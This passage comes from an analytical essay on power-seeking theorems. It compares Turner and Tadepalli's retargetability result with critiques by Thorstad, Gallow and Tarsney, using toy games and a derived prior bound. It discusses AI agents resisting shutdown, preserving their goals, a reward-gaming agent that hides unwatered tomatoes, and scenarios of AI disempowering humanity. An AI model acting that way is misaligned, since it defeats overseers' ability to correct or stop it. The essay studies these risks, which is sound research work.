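One reader of Turner and Tadepalli's post connected the theorem with Elliott Thornley's result on agents that resist shutdown, and suggested that agents that accept correction may have to care about means as well as ends. Under an EU-determined rule, means can affect the choice only if the outcomes themselves include how the agent reached them, and then the protection has to come from the utility function. Alternatively, a rule can depend on more than utility. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes one such approach, which adds safety criteria very roughly comparable to caution, modesty and patience. The theorem doesn't apply to rules of this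 kind, so it gives no reason to think they are either dangerous or safe.

Turner has had reservations about how people might use the result. When he presented the paper on the forum, he wrote that it is informative about decision-makers that care about things, for example those that choose based on how many diamonds a decision leads to. He also thought the conventional worries about "utility maximization" were subtly misguided and that sharing the theorem might make them worse.

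### Random outcomes and random actions

The random chooser in the theorem picks an ending at random and then does whatever is needed to reach it. The fact that it tends to stay alive doesn't imply that an agent pressing buttons at random would too. Turner and Tadepalli compare the difference to driving to a randomly chosen destination versus randomly turning the steering wheel.

At Pac-Man's first junction, he survives two times in three if he picks one of the three endings at random, but at most half the time if he picks left or right at random. The gap grows if the fruit is behind ten junctions in a row, each with one safe turn and one that leads to a ghost. Choosing among the endings at random still gives him a two-thirds chance of fruit, because he knows the way, while choosing each turn at random gives him a 1 in 1,024 chance.

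All the rules in Proposition A.11 therefore assume a good deal of competence. The minimizer is as skilled as the maximizer at achieving its goal, and the satisficer can carry out any plan it chooses. For an agent of limited ability, C should contain only the lotteries it knows how to bring about, and B must contain copies of A within that smaller set. For example, if Pac-Man can't get past even one ghost, his only option is death, however many outcomes with fruit exist elsewhere in the maze.

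## A designer who chooses the goal on purpose

Theorem 3.6 is about how many parameter settings favour each side, but a designer uses only one setting and normally has reasons for picking it. Inferring "this system will probably end up in B" from "most settings favour B" requires a prior over parameters, meaning a probability for each setting being the one in use. If the prior is uniform within each orbit, the inference follows immediately, but critics deny that it is uniform. One can calculate how uneven the prior can be before the count no longer supports "probably".

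### A bound with a prior in it

Turner and Tadepalli's proof ends with the count. Proving the bound below takes only one more step, but the bound is not in their paper or in the criticisms discussed later.

Let P(θ) be the prior probability of the parameter θ. Suppose the procedure is retargetable from A to B via n permutations, and each permuted parameter is at least 1/k as likely as the original:

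$$P(\phi_i\cdot\theta)\;\ge\;\frac{P(\theta)}{k}\quad\text{for every }\theta\text{ that favours }A\text{ and every }i$$

As in the proof of the theorem, write O_A and O_B for the members of an orbit that favour A and B. The n permutations send O_A to n separate batches of parameters, all inside O_B. Each batch has a total probability of at least P(O_A)/k, so

$$P(O_B)\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(\phi_i\cdot O_A)\;\ge\;\frac{n}{k}\,P(O_A)$$

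Adding up the orbits gives the same ratio for the whole prior, so a parameter that favours B is at least n/k times as likely to be in use as one that favours A. When the weights are equal, k is 1 and the ratio is n, as in the original theorem. The count guarantees that B is more likely than A only if k is less than n.

This derivation assumes that n and k are the same for every orbit and that the prior is discrete. (For a continuous prior, the same argument works with densities.) It also concerns only which side a parameter favours, which determines the outcome for a maximizer without ties but determines very little for a procedure that gives fruit a 51 per cent chance under most settings. A stronger result holds for rules that depend only on expected utility. Under the conditions of Theorem A.13, the chance of the i-th copy of A under φᵢ·u equals the chance of A under u. If the copies don't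 overlap and the inequality holds for every utility function, the overall chance of B is therefore at least n/k times the overall chance of A.

Suppose a tester wants the ghost to catch Pac-Man so that she can check the game-over screen. Pac-Man picks the ending with the highest utility, and she must assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings. Two of the six possible arrangements give death the 10. Nine times in ten she picks one of these two, each equally often, and otherwise she picks one of the other four at random by mistake. The last row of the table shows her prior, and the other two rows are for comparison.

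| Prior | Each of the 2 ghost settings | Each of the 4 fruit settings | k | n/k | Chance of fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Mildly uneven | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The tester's | 0.45 | 0.025 | 18 | 1/9 | 0.10 |

Two thirds of the settings lead to fruit in every row. In the last row Pac-Man still meets the ghost nine times in ten.

However, a large k doesn't prove that A is likely, because k depends on the least likely of the permuted parameters. If each permutation has its own kᵢ, then n/k is replaced by the sum 1/k₁ + … + 1/kₙ, and a single likely mistake can decide the result. Suppose the tester tends to mix up the codes for the ghost and the cherry, so that each ghost or cherry setting has a probability of 0.24, while each of the two apple settings has a probability of 0.02. Now k is 12 and n/k is 1/6, but the sum is 1 + 1/12 and Pac-Man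 eats fruit 52 per cent of the time. Almost all the danger comes from confusing the ghost with the cherry, and adding mistakes that nobody makes wouldn't increase it.

### Goals with short descriptions

A prior over goals can be uneven for reasons other than a designer's intention. Simple goals may be easier to write down, or easier to reach through training, than complicated ones. A standard way to express this is to fix a language and halve a goal's prior probability for every extra bit in its shortest description.

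Suppose a goal ranks shutdown first among d outcomes. We can describe a permuted version by adding "now swap shutdown with outcome number j" to the original description. Naming one of d outcomes takes about log₂(d) bits, and the instruction to swap takes some fixed number c. The swapped goal is then at least 1/(d·2ᶜ) as likely as the original, so k is at most d·2ᶜ. But B can contain at most d − 1 copies of shutdown, so the resulting bound n/k is always below 1. For a prior of this kind, the count can't guarantee that goals that favour staying on are more likely.

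With 1,024 outcomes, 1,023 of which require staying on, naming an outcome takes 10 bits. If the instruction takes 3 more, k is 8,192 and n/k is about one eighth. Adding outcomes doesn't raise this ratio, because the bits needed to name an outcome make each swapped goal less likely by the same factor by which the copies outnumber the original. In a toy example Turner has mentioned, n is 10¹⁸² and naming one outcome takes about 605 bits.

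The bound also limits how much safety one can expect from simplicity. In the example with 1,024 outcomes, goals that favour shutdown are at most about eight times as likely as goals that favour staying on, so the chance of a goal that favours staying on is at least about one in nine, ignoring ties. If the language needed many more bits to describe swaps, this guarantee would be too weak to matter.

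The cancellation depends on how steep the penalty is. If each extra bit divides the probability by √2 instead of 2, a 10-bit name divides it by 32, and the 1,023 swapped goals together outweigh the original by about 32 to one, before counting the penalty for the instruction. The cancellation also requires that the swapped goals have no shorter descriptions of their own. "As many diamonds as possible" is a short description that doesn't use a numbered list of outcomes, and an agent with that goal has a reason to stay on. A prior that favours short descriptions could therefore favour B.

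In a related comment on Turner's forum post about satisficers, a reader said that people tend to specify "natural" utility functions, such as continuous ones or ones that depend on only a few quantities, while the theorems cover sets of utility functions that include every permutation. The reader expected the basic argument to hold for most natural functions but wasn't sure how far it would generalise. Turner replied that he had meant to cover this with one of his listed limitations, that the results ignore how people express reward functions in practice.

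### Two places where a distribution remains

Proposition A.11 appears to get around the need for a prior because, for nearly all its rules, it holds for most permutations of any distribution over utility functions, including the tester's.

Permuting her prior gives three priors. One puts the two 0.45s on the settings that rank death first, one on those that rank the cherry first, and one on those that rank the apple first. Fruit has a probability of 0.10 under the first, which is her actual prior, and 0.95 under the other two. The proposition is correct because two of the three priors favor fruit, but hers is the exception, as the designers' prior was in the robot example.

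Someone might go up a level and ask how likely each of the three priors is. If they are equally likely, every setting again has a probability of 1/6. If the designer's prior has a probability of 80 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, Pac-Man eats fruit 27 per cent of the time. Both answers come from mixing the three priors, and a mixture of priors over parameters is itself a prior over parameters, so the bound still applies (k is about 5.4 in the 80 per cent case). However many levels one adds, someone has to assign the probabilities at the top.

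The other distribution is in the definition of power. Turner and Tadepalli keep the 2021 definition, which averages over a range of reward functions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which reward functions go into the average. If all the weight is on the function that gives a reward of 1 in shutdown and 0 elsewhere, the shutdown state has a power of 1, the maximum, and every state in the right room has a power of 0. Thorstad (2024) points out in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that an agent that regards shutdown as best could therefore "seek power" by shutting itself down.

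This average weakens the argument less than a prior over the agent's goals would, because it needn't describe the agent. A miser's savings give him power even if he will never spend them, since "power" here means what someone could do with the money. In the same way, a broad range of reward functions can be used to measure the power of an agent with one known goal. Somebody has to choose that range, and a broad, symmetrical one favours open options from the start. But we can avoid this choice by predicting only that the agent will stay on, without making any claim about power.

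### Thorstad on designers and luck

Thorstad calls the neglect of the person choosing the goal "designer neutrality". The 2021 model includes almost nothing about the people who build the agent. It assumes that the agent has some reward function, and the theorems show that permuting a desirable one gives many undesirable ones. Thorstad objects that we want to know what will happen given the choices human designers will make, and that we learn at most that designers should use some judgment from what might happen if nobody used any. He allows that good reward functions may be hard to choose, but thinks anyone who relies on this has to argue for it.

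In terms of the bound, such an argument would have to show that k is small or that at least a few of the harmful permutations are likely. Neither theorem contains information about this.

Thorstad also considers two readings of what a claim about "most" permutations could mean for an actual agent. On the internal reading, the claim is about how an agent with given beliefs about its reward will act. But such an agent maximizes expected reward given those beliefs, which already include any uncertainty about its reward. The fact that a different action would be best under permuted beliefs gives it no further reason to do anything. On the external reading, the designers or the environment could easily have been different enough to produce a permuted reward function, which a sophisticated agent would then have learned. Thorstad thinks this underestimates what designers can do, and again asks for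 an argument.

Thorstad develops the point in his 2026 paper, calling it "motivational inertness". He imagines the robot with a value of 3 for shutdown, 2 for each of the further spots on the left, 1 for each of those on the right and 0 for everything else. With these values, the robot shuts itself down. Most permutations of the values would make it stay on, but the robot acts on its own values, so the permutations matter only if it could easily have had one of them. Thorstad suggests that the natural way to understand the worry is that the robot is lucky to want shutdown, and that slightly different training would have given it other values.

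To test this, he turns to his own values. When an old lady wants to cross the street, he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives someone who thinks robbery mildly good and helping terrible. He finds it implausible that he could easily have been that person, though with different parents, genes and upbringing he might have been a different one. He then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. Now 18 of the 24 permutations make some crime the best option, up from one of two, yet the extra options hardly make him more likely to commit a crime. The 2024 paper has an earlier version of this example, with insults in place of blackmail, and makes the narrower point that an agent with even moderate moral understanding and motivation is unlikely to do wrong just because many wrongs are available.

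This is convincing as an argument about swaps. If each swapped ranking is a million times less likely than the original, the bound is three in a million for three crimes and one in ten thousand for a hundred.

It is less convincing as a reason to expect good behaviour, because people who rob old ladies seldom value robbery for its own sake. They want the money and don't care enough about the victim. Suppose Thorstad's −100 for robbing an old lady is made up of 5 for the money and −105 for the harm to her. If he cared only 3 per cent as much about the harm, robbing her would be worth about 1.9, which is more than the 1 for helping. This change isn't a swap, so the new pair of values isn't in the orbit of the old one. Thorstad calls something similar "catastrophic underweighting", in which an agent assigns far too little disvalue to some kinds of human disempowerment. He argues that the familiar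 examples of faulty goals don't show that it is likely. The improbability of swapped values doesn't settle that separate debate.

The comparison with a person also assumes a lot about training. Thorstad says he has in mind agents with significant but imperfect capacities for learning values, trained in reasonably well-selected environments. The 2021 model doesn't include learning, so we can't use it to determine whether a given system fits this description.

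### Does the criticism reach the 2022 theorem?

Thorstad argues in detail against the 2021 model in both of his papers. In the later one, he says many of his remarks should generalise to the theorems that extend that model, including those in the 2022 paper.

The objection that designers choose goals on purpose also applies to the 2022 theorem, which includes even less about who chooses the parameter. The bound shows that inferring "probably" from "most" fails in the same way whatever the parameter is, even if it is just a number.

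The argument about luck is about an agent's values, but the parameter in the 2022 theorem may be something else, so the argument needs some adjustment. Suppose θ is the reward function that a company uses in training. The company knows θ exactly, because its engineers wrote it. They may not know p(B | θ), the chance that training on this reward function produces an agent that ends up in B. Thorstad's question about whether the agent could easily have had different values then becomes two questions. The first is whether the engineers could easily have written a permuted reward function, and the second is whether the function they did write could have led to a different goal. The theorem compares different reward functions, so it does not help answer the second question.

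Turner and Tadepalli try to connect reward functions to goals in a passage they label as speculation. A highly capable agent may come to pursue goals it represents internally, and they think different reward functions would instil different goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would presumably change that person's priorities. If so, they predict that for most settings of the reward function, advanced reinforcement learning will train policies that tend to seek power. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond the formal results and needs its own detailed argument. He seems right, but even if the speculation is correct, the prediction is about most settings of the reward function, and a company that uses one setting still needs to know how it came to choose that setting.

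Retargetability can even help a designer. In the example with six numbers, a tester who knows that only 1 leads to the ghost can choose 1 and get the ghost every time. She couldn't do this if the procedure picked fruit whatever the number, although the theorem implies a tendency towards fruit in both cases.

### Choosing on purpose without knowing the result

All this assumes that the tester knows what the numbers do. Suppose she doesn't. She wants the ghost and turns the dial to 4. She has chosen on purpose, but if nothing she knows distinguishes one position from another, she should expect the ghost only one time in six. Choosing on purpose breaks the symmetry only to the extent that the chooser can tell which settings would produce what she wants.

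The strongest support for Turner's side is that people can't foresee where the objectives they specify will lead, which he thinks is a large part of why alignment is hard. He also argued that the more ways we could have made a mistake, the more likely it is a priori that we made one. In his view, we need either to really know what we are doing or to have processes that are somehow hard to get wrong.

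Real designers only partly know what behaviour their chosen goal will reward. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Its designers chose the reward deliberately and for a sensible purpose, but the reward was as high for not seeing the dry tomatoes as for watering them. Thorstad accepts that such mistakes happen and may go undetected, but he denies that they show agents will go wrong badly enough to disempower humanity.

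Turner's remark about the number of ways to mess up is true if each new way is about as likely as the old ones, but often it isn't. A four-digit PIN has 9,999 wrong versions. Someone who guesses it will almost certainly be wrong, while someone who knows it and mistypes one digit in a hundred will get it wrong about 4 per cent of the time. A ten-digit PIN has about a million times as many wrong versions, but the same person's error rate rises only to about 10 per cent, roughly in line with the number of digits. The number of wrong versions determines the chance of error only for the person who is guessing. How closely AI designers resemble that person depends on how much they know about what their objectives lead to, which is hard to measure and probably differs a great deal between systems.

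### Turner's ways out

The first way Turner lists to escape the theorems' conclusion is to know enough about which objectives one will specify to rule out most of the power-seeking members of the orbit in advance. His example, which he calls contrived, is an agent that sees a green pixel if and only if it has sought power, with a utility function known to give zero whenever the pixel appears. Knowing this would be enough to abandon the default expectation that the agent has an incentive to seek power. The permuted versions that reward power-seeking now have zero probability, so no finite k exists and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

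He thought this approach was risky because it relies on predicting what an objective will lead to. His own example shows how easily a designer can make a mistake. A utility of zero deters the agent only if it can get more than zero without seeking power. If every harmless outcome has a utility of −1, the agent does best by making the green pixel appear.

The designer could also use a procedure with a built-in bias towards A. Turner's main example is imitation learning, where the system copies the behaviour in its training data instead of ranking options by expected utility. The designer doesn't need to find one good setting among many bad ones, because the bias holds whatever the utility function is. Turner concluded that an expressive language for directing an AI system may be the wrong thing to want, and that a less flexible procedure might be safer.

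The proofs also need exact symmetries, which may not hold. Turner expected that they often wouldn't, but this did little to reassure him. Adding a small amount of irregular randomness to an environment would break the symmetry, and he saw no reason why agents would then stop tending to stay alive. He similarly doubted that the danger would disappear in models the theorems don't cover, such as those with infinitely many states or those where the agent sees only part of the world.

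The last item on the list is to build no agent. With "microscope AI", people train a model and study it to learn what it has discovered, without letting it act.

Turner added that we may not want to escape these incentives completely, because we probably want capable agents that will seek power on our behalf. Turner and Tadepalli give the modest example of a robotic cartographer whose owners would want it to prevent its own deactivation. A designer who builds such a robot deliberately picks a setting that favours staying on. The theorem's count includes both this setting and those that would make the robot stay on against its owners' wishes.

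## Gallow and Tarsney: results that state their assumptions about goals

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem needs no prior over goals, so anyone who wants a probability from it has to supply a prior. Two philosophers who studied power-seeking in agents with unknown goals started with a prior. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He thinks it is fair to worry that training a system for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task, but he sets this aside.

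### Sia's random desires

Gallow's agent is a superintelligence called Sia. A function D represents her desires by assigning a number to every possible world (a complete way for things to turn out), with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy her desires better. She picks the act A with the highest expected utility, which is the average of D(W) over all worlds W, weighted by P_A(W), the probability she gives to W on the supposition that she does A.

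In what Gallow calls a "grand world" decision, a world includes a record of what Sia did, so two different acts can never lead to the same world. Sia can therefore care about the act itself. If she wants to calculate the digits of π, she may prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to repurpose humanity's atoms.

Gallow calls her desires randomly sampled if our probabilities for D meet three main conditions:

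1. We expect every world to satisfy her to the same degree, μ.
2. For each world, a value some distance above μ is as likely as a value the same distance below it.
3. Learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

He proves that such a Sia is exactly as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, whatever the two acts are. With three or more acts, however, they need not be equally likely to come out on top. To show this, Gallow adds the assumption that the values of worlds are independent draws from a single normal distribution. Our uncertainty about the expected utility of A is then proportional to

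$$\lVert P_A\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

This quantity is 1 if A leads to one world for certain, and it shrinks as A spreads its probability over more worlds. The average value of many worlds tends to be close to μ, while the value of a single world can easily be far above or below it. An act's value has to be far above μ for it to be the best of several, so Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance.

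The bias is modest. In Gallow's illustration, Sia picks three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. The figures are the same if one act has a certain result, another leads to one of two worlds with equal chance, and the last leads to one of four worlds with equal chance. No act in this model can have a probability above 50 per cent, because an act must beat every rival to be chosen, and it beats any given rival only half the time. Gallow also proves that each of n acts has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is a quarter when there are three.

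### Keeping options and keeping desires

The biases can be larger when Sia makes several choices in a row. In one of Gallow's games, she sees a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait. Suppose there are ten prizes and she has to take the last one if she gets that far. If she commits to a complete plan at the start, nine of the ten plans begin by waiting. If she instead predicts what her later self will do, she compares the first prize with the best of the other nine. Either way, when the prizes' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, she waits on the first day nine times in ten.

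Gallow finds that the agent is similarly biased towards keeping her current desires. Suppose she can either choose between *a* and *b* with the desires she has now, or first adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. Changing her desires leads to one world, while keeping them leads to whichever of two worlds she now likes better. If how much she likes each of the three worlds is drawn from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three. Gallow claims only that the chance is above one half, and that the mechanism probably applies to many other decisions.

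*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, disputes the idea that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. It mainly argues that an agent that drops a goal isn't neglecting the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This challenges the claim that rationality requires Sia to keep her desires, but the two-in-three figure still holds for an agent that ranks its possible futures by its present desires, as Gallow assumes Sia does.

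Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. An option that leaves more choices for later can also risk death. Suppose Sia, Gallow's hypothetical AI, can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. With at most nine rounds, there are ten possible plans, and nine of them begin with pulling the trigger. If she is equally likely to choose each plan, she has a 90% chance of risking her life in the first round.

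He is also unconvinced that the biases point towards eliminating humanity. The result of an attack would depend on how people responded, so attacking might leave more to chance than the alternatives. Other agents also tend to force decisions on Sia, so a future without them might offer her fewer choices. An act can also be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion say 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone says either.

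Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what would help an agent from what it would be rational for the agent to pursue, since the pursuit itself has drawbacks and risks. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

### Which of Gallow's results need his distribution

Gallow posted a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), on a forum, where several readers objected to the condition that Sia's desires for different worlds are independent. They expected her to value similar worlds similarly.

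Any two acts still have even odds of being preferred despite this objection. This result needs only the weaker assumption that Sia is as likely to have any set of desires as its mirror image, in which every value above μ becomes equally far below it, and vice versa. Reversing the values this way reverses her preference between the two acts, however closely the values of similar worlds are linked. But the lower limit for three or more acts no longer holds. If A is a compromise whose value is always halfway between those of B and C, she never strictly prefers A to both, even though she prefers A to each of them half the time.

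Without mirror symmetry, even a comparison of two acts can favour one of them. Suppose Pac-Man must choose between the ghost and a machine that gives him a cherry or an apple at random. Each ending independently has a utility of 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. He strictly prefers the ghost 17 per cent of the time and the machine 10 per cent, and is otherwise indifferent. Swapping the probabilities of 10 and 0 swaps the two percentages.

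Another objection in the comments was that Gallow's even odds apply to two complete plans, whereas instrumental convergence is about whether most of the best plans share a first step. Nearly all of the best plans could begin with improving technology even if any two plans are equally likely to be preferred. This objection seems right, and the game with ten prizes is an example. Gallow had told the same critic that plans that gain control early are favored because they are more numerous but disfavored because they are less predictable, and that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

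The critic proposed removing both biases by making the world predictable and keeping the number of available actions fixed, so that technology only makes each action's effect larger. Whether a bias remains then depends on whether the values of the resulting worlds are independent. Suppose ten plans without technology lead to nearly identical worlds, and ten plans with technology lead to very different ones. If all twenty values are independent draws from the same distribution, the best plan is equally likely to come from either group. If the nearly identical worlds all have the same value, they amount to a single draw, and the best plan uses technology with probability 10/11. Gallow's independence condition therefore obscures one of the main reasons to expect agents to want more control.

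### Tarsney's decision trees

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney replies to Gallow and Thorstad, whose arguments he reads as showing that the idea of convergent power-seeking lacks support. He thinks the idea is partly right and tries to state it precisely.

His agent moves through a finite decision tree until it reaches one of at least three outcomes. Some forks in the tree are the agent's choices, and others are chance events. A strategy specifies all the agent's choices and so gives a lottery over the outcomes. Each branch the agent can take gives it access to a set of lotteries, and it takes the branch that contains the lottery with the highest expected utility.

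Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals with a probability distribution over utility functions that meets three conditions. It must be symmetric, so that permuting a utility function doesn't change its probability. It can't rule out any region of possible utility functions. And it must give probability zero to indifference among all outcomes. He doesn't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent. He calls an agent whose utility function is drawn from such a distribution a random agent, and his results must hold for every distribution of this kind.

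Convergence has three strengths, each defined for a choice between two branches, one of which ranks higher on some measure. The ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to take the higher branch as the lower one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to take the higher branch, and absolutely convergent if the agent takes it with probability 1.

Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries and makes "wider" precise in four ways. The last column of the table lists the conditions each guarantee places on the distribution.

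| Power relation | The more powerful branch offers | Strongest convergence | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | every lottery the other offers, plus more | strict | some chance of a goal that the extra lotteries serve better |
| Interiority | a set that extends beyond the other's in every direction | absolute | an agent that isn't completely indifferent |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion after relabelling outcomes | weak | symmetry |
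| Permuted interiority | interiority after relabelling outcomes | strict | symmetry, with no region of goals ruled out |

The guarantee for interiority holds for every goal except complete indifference, including one that a designer chose, so the random-goals objection doesn't affect it. Money, energy or computing power might give an agent power of this kind if they raised its chance of success at everything. The result implies that an agent will accept some small risk to reach the more powerful position, so it isn't trivial. But Tarsney admits that real choices rarely fit the two relations without relabelling, because most actions close off some possibilities that others leave open.

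He argues that survival usually fits, with a little idealization, because by doing nothing a living agent can bring about whatever would have happened after its death. Pac-Man's junction doesn't fit, because turning right puts the ghost out of reach, so only permuted inclusion applies there. Only permuted inclusion applies to Gallow's grand worlds too, since two acts that can never lead to the same world can't lead to the same lottery. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two philosophers comes from this choice of model.

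Tarsney accepts that if agents could be averse to power-seeking itself, no goal would be absolutely convergent. He suspects the weaker forms of convergence would still hold, because someone ignorant of an agent's preferences has no reason to think it more likely to be averse to power-seeking than attracted to it. This is reasonable under complete ignorance, but developers who train a system to avoid seizing power are not completely ignorant of its preferences.

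### Agents that are easy or hard to please

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of decision trees can be even weakly convergent. His counterexample has three outcomes. One branch lets the agent eliminate one outcome, leaving the other two at 1/2 each. The other branch lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving the other two at 1/5 each.

If two outcomes are worth 1 and the third is worth 0, eliminating the bad one gives an expected utility of 1, while the other branch gives 4/5. If just one outcome is worth 1, eliminating a worthless one gives 1/2, while raising the probability of the good one gives 3/5. An agent that is easy to please therefore does better by eliminating the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please does better by making the best outcome more likely. We can't say which kind of power is greater without some information about the agent's goals.

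If utilities are independent and uniform, the agent chooses elimination whenever the middle outcome's utility is more than a third of the way from the worst to the best, which happens with probability 2/3. Tarsney's conditions also allow distributions concentrated on agents that choose elimination or on agents that don't, so the probability can be close to 1 or 0.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem because it gives every agent its best outcome. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be informative about agents with a good chance of such power, unless seeking it requires large sacrifices or their prospects without it are already very good. Convergence may not be very informative about agents in a world with many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and can make them lose other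 things they want.

The better an agent's prospects without an attempt at absolute power, the less risk of failure it will accept in making one. Suppose its worst outcome is worth 0, its best is worth 1, and a failed attempt leads to the worst. If its prospects without an attempt are worth 0.9, it will accept at most a 10 per cent chance of failure. If they are worth 0.3, it will accept up to 70 per cent.

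Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite both papers in a reply to critics of their work on AI risk, and regard the question as still open. They suggest strengthening convergence arguments by assuming more about the environment. If people constantly destroyed AI systems, replaced them with better ones and frustrated their goals, a desire for power would be more likely to lead to catastrophe. In the calculation above, this treatment lowers the value of not seeking power and so raises the risk an agent will accept. But the argument depends on a forecast of how people will treat AI systems.

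### What a count over orbits adds

For Gallow's two multi-step examples, counting over orbits gives the same numbers as his probabilities. Setting ties aside, waiting for a later prize beats taking the first by nine to one in every orbit, and keeping the current desires beats changing them by two to one. The results match because identical independent draws make all members of an orbit equally likely. Tarsney's symmetry is enough for this, so the match doesn't depend on the normal distribution, or even on independence.

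Counting over orbits can therefore supply some of the numbers that Tarsney leaves for future work because, he says, they generally require a precise distribution. At Pac-Man's junction, his permuted inclusion guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to go for the fruit. Counting over orbits gives odds of two to one for every symmetric distribution, ignoring ties. This is the n/k bound with k equal to 1.

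The 2022 theorem also covers satisficing and other decision rules that don't maximize expected utility, while Gallow and Tarsney both assume agents that do maximize it. Tarsney groups the 2022 theorem with results about agents that maximize a discounted sum of rewards, but that description fits the 2021 theorems better.

Counting over orbits gives no result where no suitable relabelling exists. It can't reproduce Gallow's 38, 33 and 29 per cent, because no permutation turns a certain result into a coin toss. In Tarsney's counterexample, every member of the easy-to-please orbit favours elimination and every member of the hard-to-please orbit favours the other branch, so neither branch is favoured across all orbits. Counting over orbits, like Tarsney's symmetry, also ignores similarity between outcomes.

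The count's biggest drawback is that it includes no stated condition on goals for critics to reject. If critics reject one of Gallow's conditions, they can check which of his conclusions no longer follow, as readers of his draft began to do. Tarsney states his symmetry condition and says explicitly that he has given no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be anything close to random. Gallow asked one critic which distribution he should have used instead. Another reader of the draft thought the only non-arbitrary choice was the distribution of goals that actual training produces, and saw no clear sign that it favours dangerous goals.

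## Montezuma's Revenge: counting actions or counting outcomes

A count over orbits needs no stated condition on goals, but someone still has to choose what the permutations rearrange. Turner and Tadepalli use *Montezuma's Revenge* to show how much depends on this choice. In this Atari adventure game, the player explores a trap-filled temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is notoriously hard for AI agents because it rarely gives rewards. The player starts on a platform in the first room and has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Going down takes the player down a ladder.

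### Five opening actions

Suppose an agent has a reward for each opening action and takes the action with the highest reward. The set A contains only "down", and B contains the other four actions. As at Pac-Man's junction, each action in B gives one swap, so n is 4. If the five rewards are all different, they can be assigned to the actions in 120 ways. "Down" is best in 24 of them, and some other action is best in the other 96.

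Now suppose the agent will die unless it goes down first. The rewards for the five actions are the same as before, so under most settings the agent still avoids "down". But the 2021 theorems are about rewards for outcomes, and under most settings of those rewards it is optimal to stay alive, which here requires going down. Whether the agent goes down under most settings therefore depends on whether the rewards are for actions or for outcomes.

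These statements are about different settings, so they don't conflict. If the agent cares only about outcomes, each of the four fatal actions is worth the same as death, and "down" is worth as much as the best outcome it leads to. Swapping the values of "down" and "jump" would make jumping worth as much as that best outcome, even though jumping kills the agent. No reward function over outcomes has this effect. Turner and Tadepalli therefore say that the optimal policies here are retargetable across future consequences but not across the immediate choice of action.

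### The same game, counted five ways

The counts are easy to compare in a miniature version of the game that lasts three steps, with the agent pressing one of five buttons at each step. If the agent doesn't press "down" first, it dies and sees the same death screen until the end, whatever else it presses. If it presses "down" first, every choice of the next two buttons produces a different sequence of screens, but some sequences end on the same screen, so there are nine possible final screens.

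The agent always picks the option that gives it the highest reward. The table shows what happens when the rewards depend on different things, with no two rewards equal.

| What the reward depends on | Possibilities that start with "down" | Possibilities that don't | Count over the orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First button | 1 | 4 | 4 to 1 against "down" |
| Whole sequence of buttons | 25 | 100 | 4 to 1 against "down" |
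| Whole sequence of screens | 25 | 1 | 25 to 1 for "down" |
| Final screen | 9 | 1 | 9 to 1 for "down" |
| Whether the agent is alive at the end | 1 | 1 | even |

The game is the same in every row. In the row where the reward depends on the sequence of buttons, pressing "left" and then "jump" differs from pressing "left" and then "up", even though the agent is dead both times, so death no longer covers only a small set of possibilities. Gallow's grand worlds, which include a record of what Sia did, resemble this row.

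Turner found a similar pattern for optimal agents in general. He found no convergence on power if the utility function can depend on the full history of actions and observations, strong convergence if it depends only on the history of observations, and moderate convergence if it depends on states. In a deterministic world, any history that begins with one action can be swapped with a history that begins with another, so no single first action has an advantage over another. If the history leaves out actions, those swaps are no longer available, and the agent's later options begin to matter.

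The last row is based on another of Turner's observations. The tendency can disappear when the reward depends on a crude enough description of the world, even if it was 1,000 to one or stronger for rewards over individual states. A designer who assigns one number to being alive and another to being dead can order them in only two ways, one of which gives death the higher reward.

### Which count applies to an agent?

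The relevant permutations are those of whatever the agent's choice depends on, which one could find out by changing the game. If a designer moved the ladder so that "left" became the only safe action, an agent with rewards for final screens would start going left, even though its rewards hadn't changed. An agent with rewards for buttons would keep pressing the same button.

Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less concerning than retargetability over final outcomes, but less useful in practice. This seems right. An agent that prefers pressing "down" won't take elaborate steps to stay alive, but it won't finish the game either, because finishing requires pressing different buttons in different places. People who want a system to complete tasks therefore have a reason to build one whose choices depend on outcomes.

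That reason comes from what designers want, not from the theorem. Suppose someone doesn't know whether an agent in the miniature game has rewards for first buttons or for final screens, and treats all arrangements of each kind as equally likely. The chance of "down" is 20 per cent for rewards over buttons and 90 per cent for rewards over final screens. If the two kinds of agent are equally likely, the chance is 55 per cent. Even someone who accepts equal weights within an orbit therefore has to choose which orbit to use, and that choice can reverse the prediction.

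### A reward for every final screen

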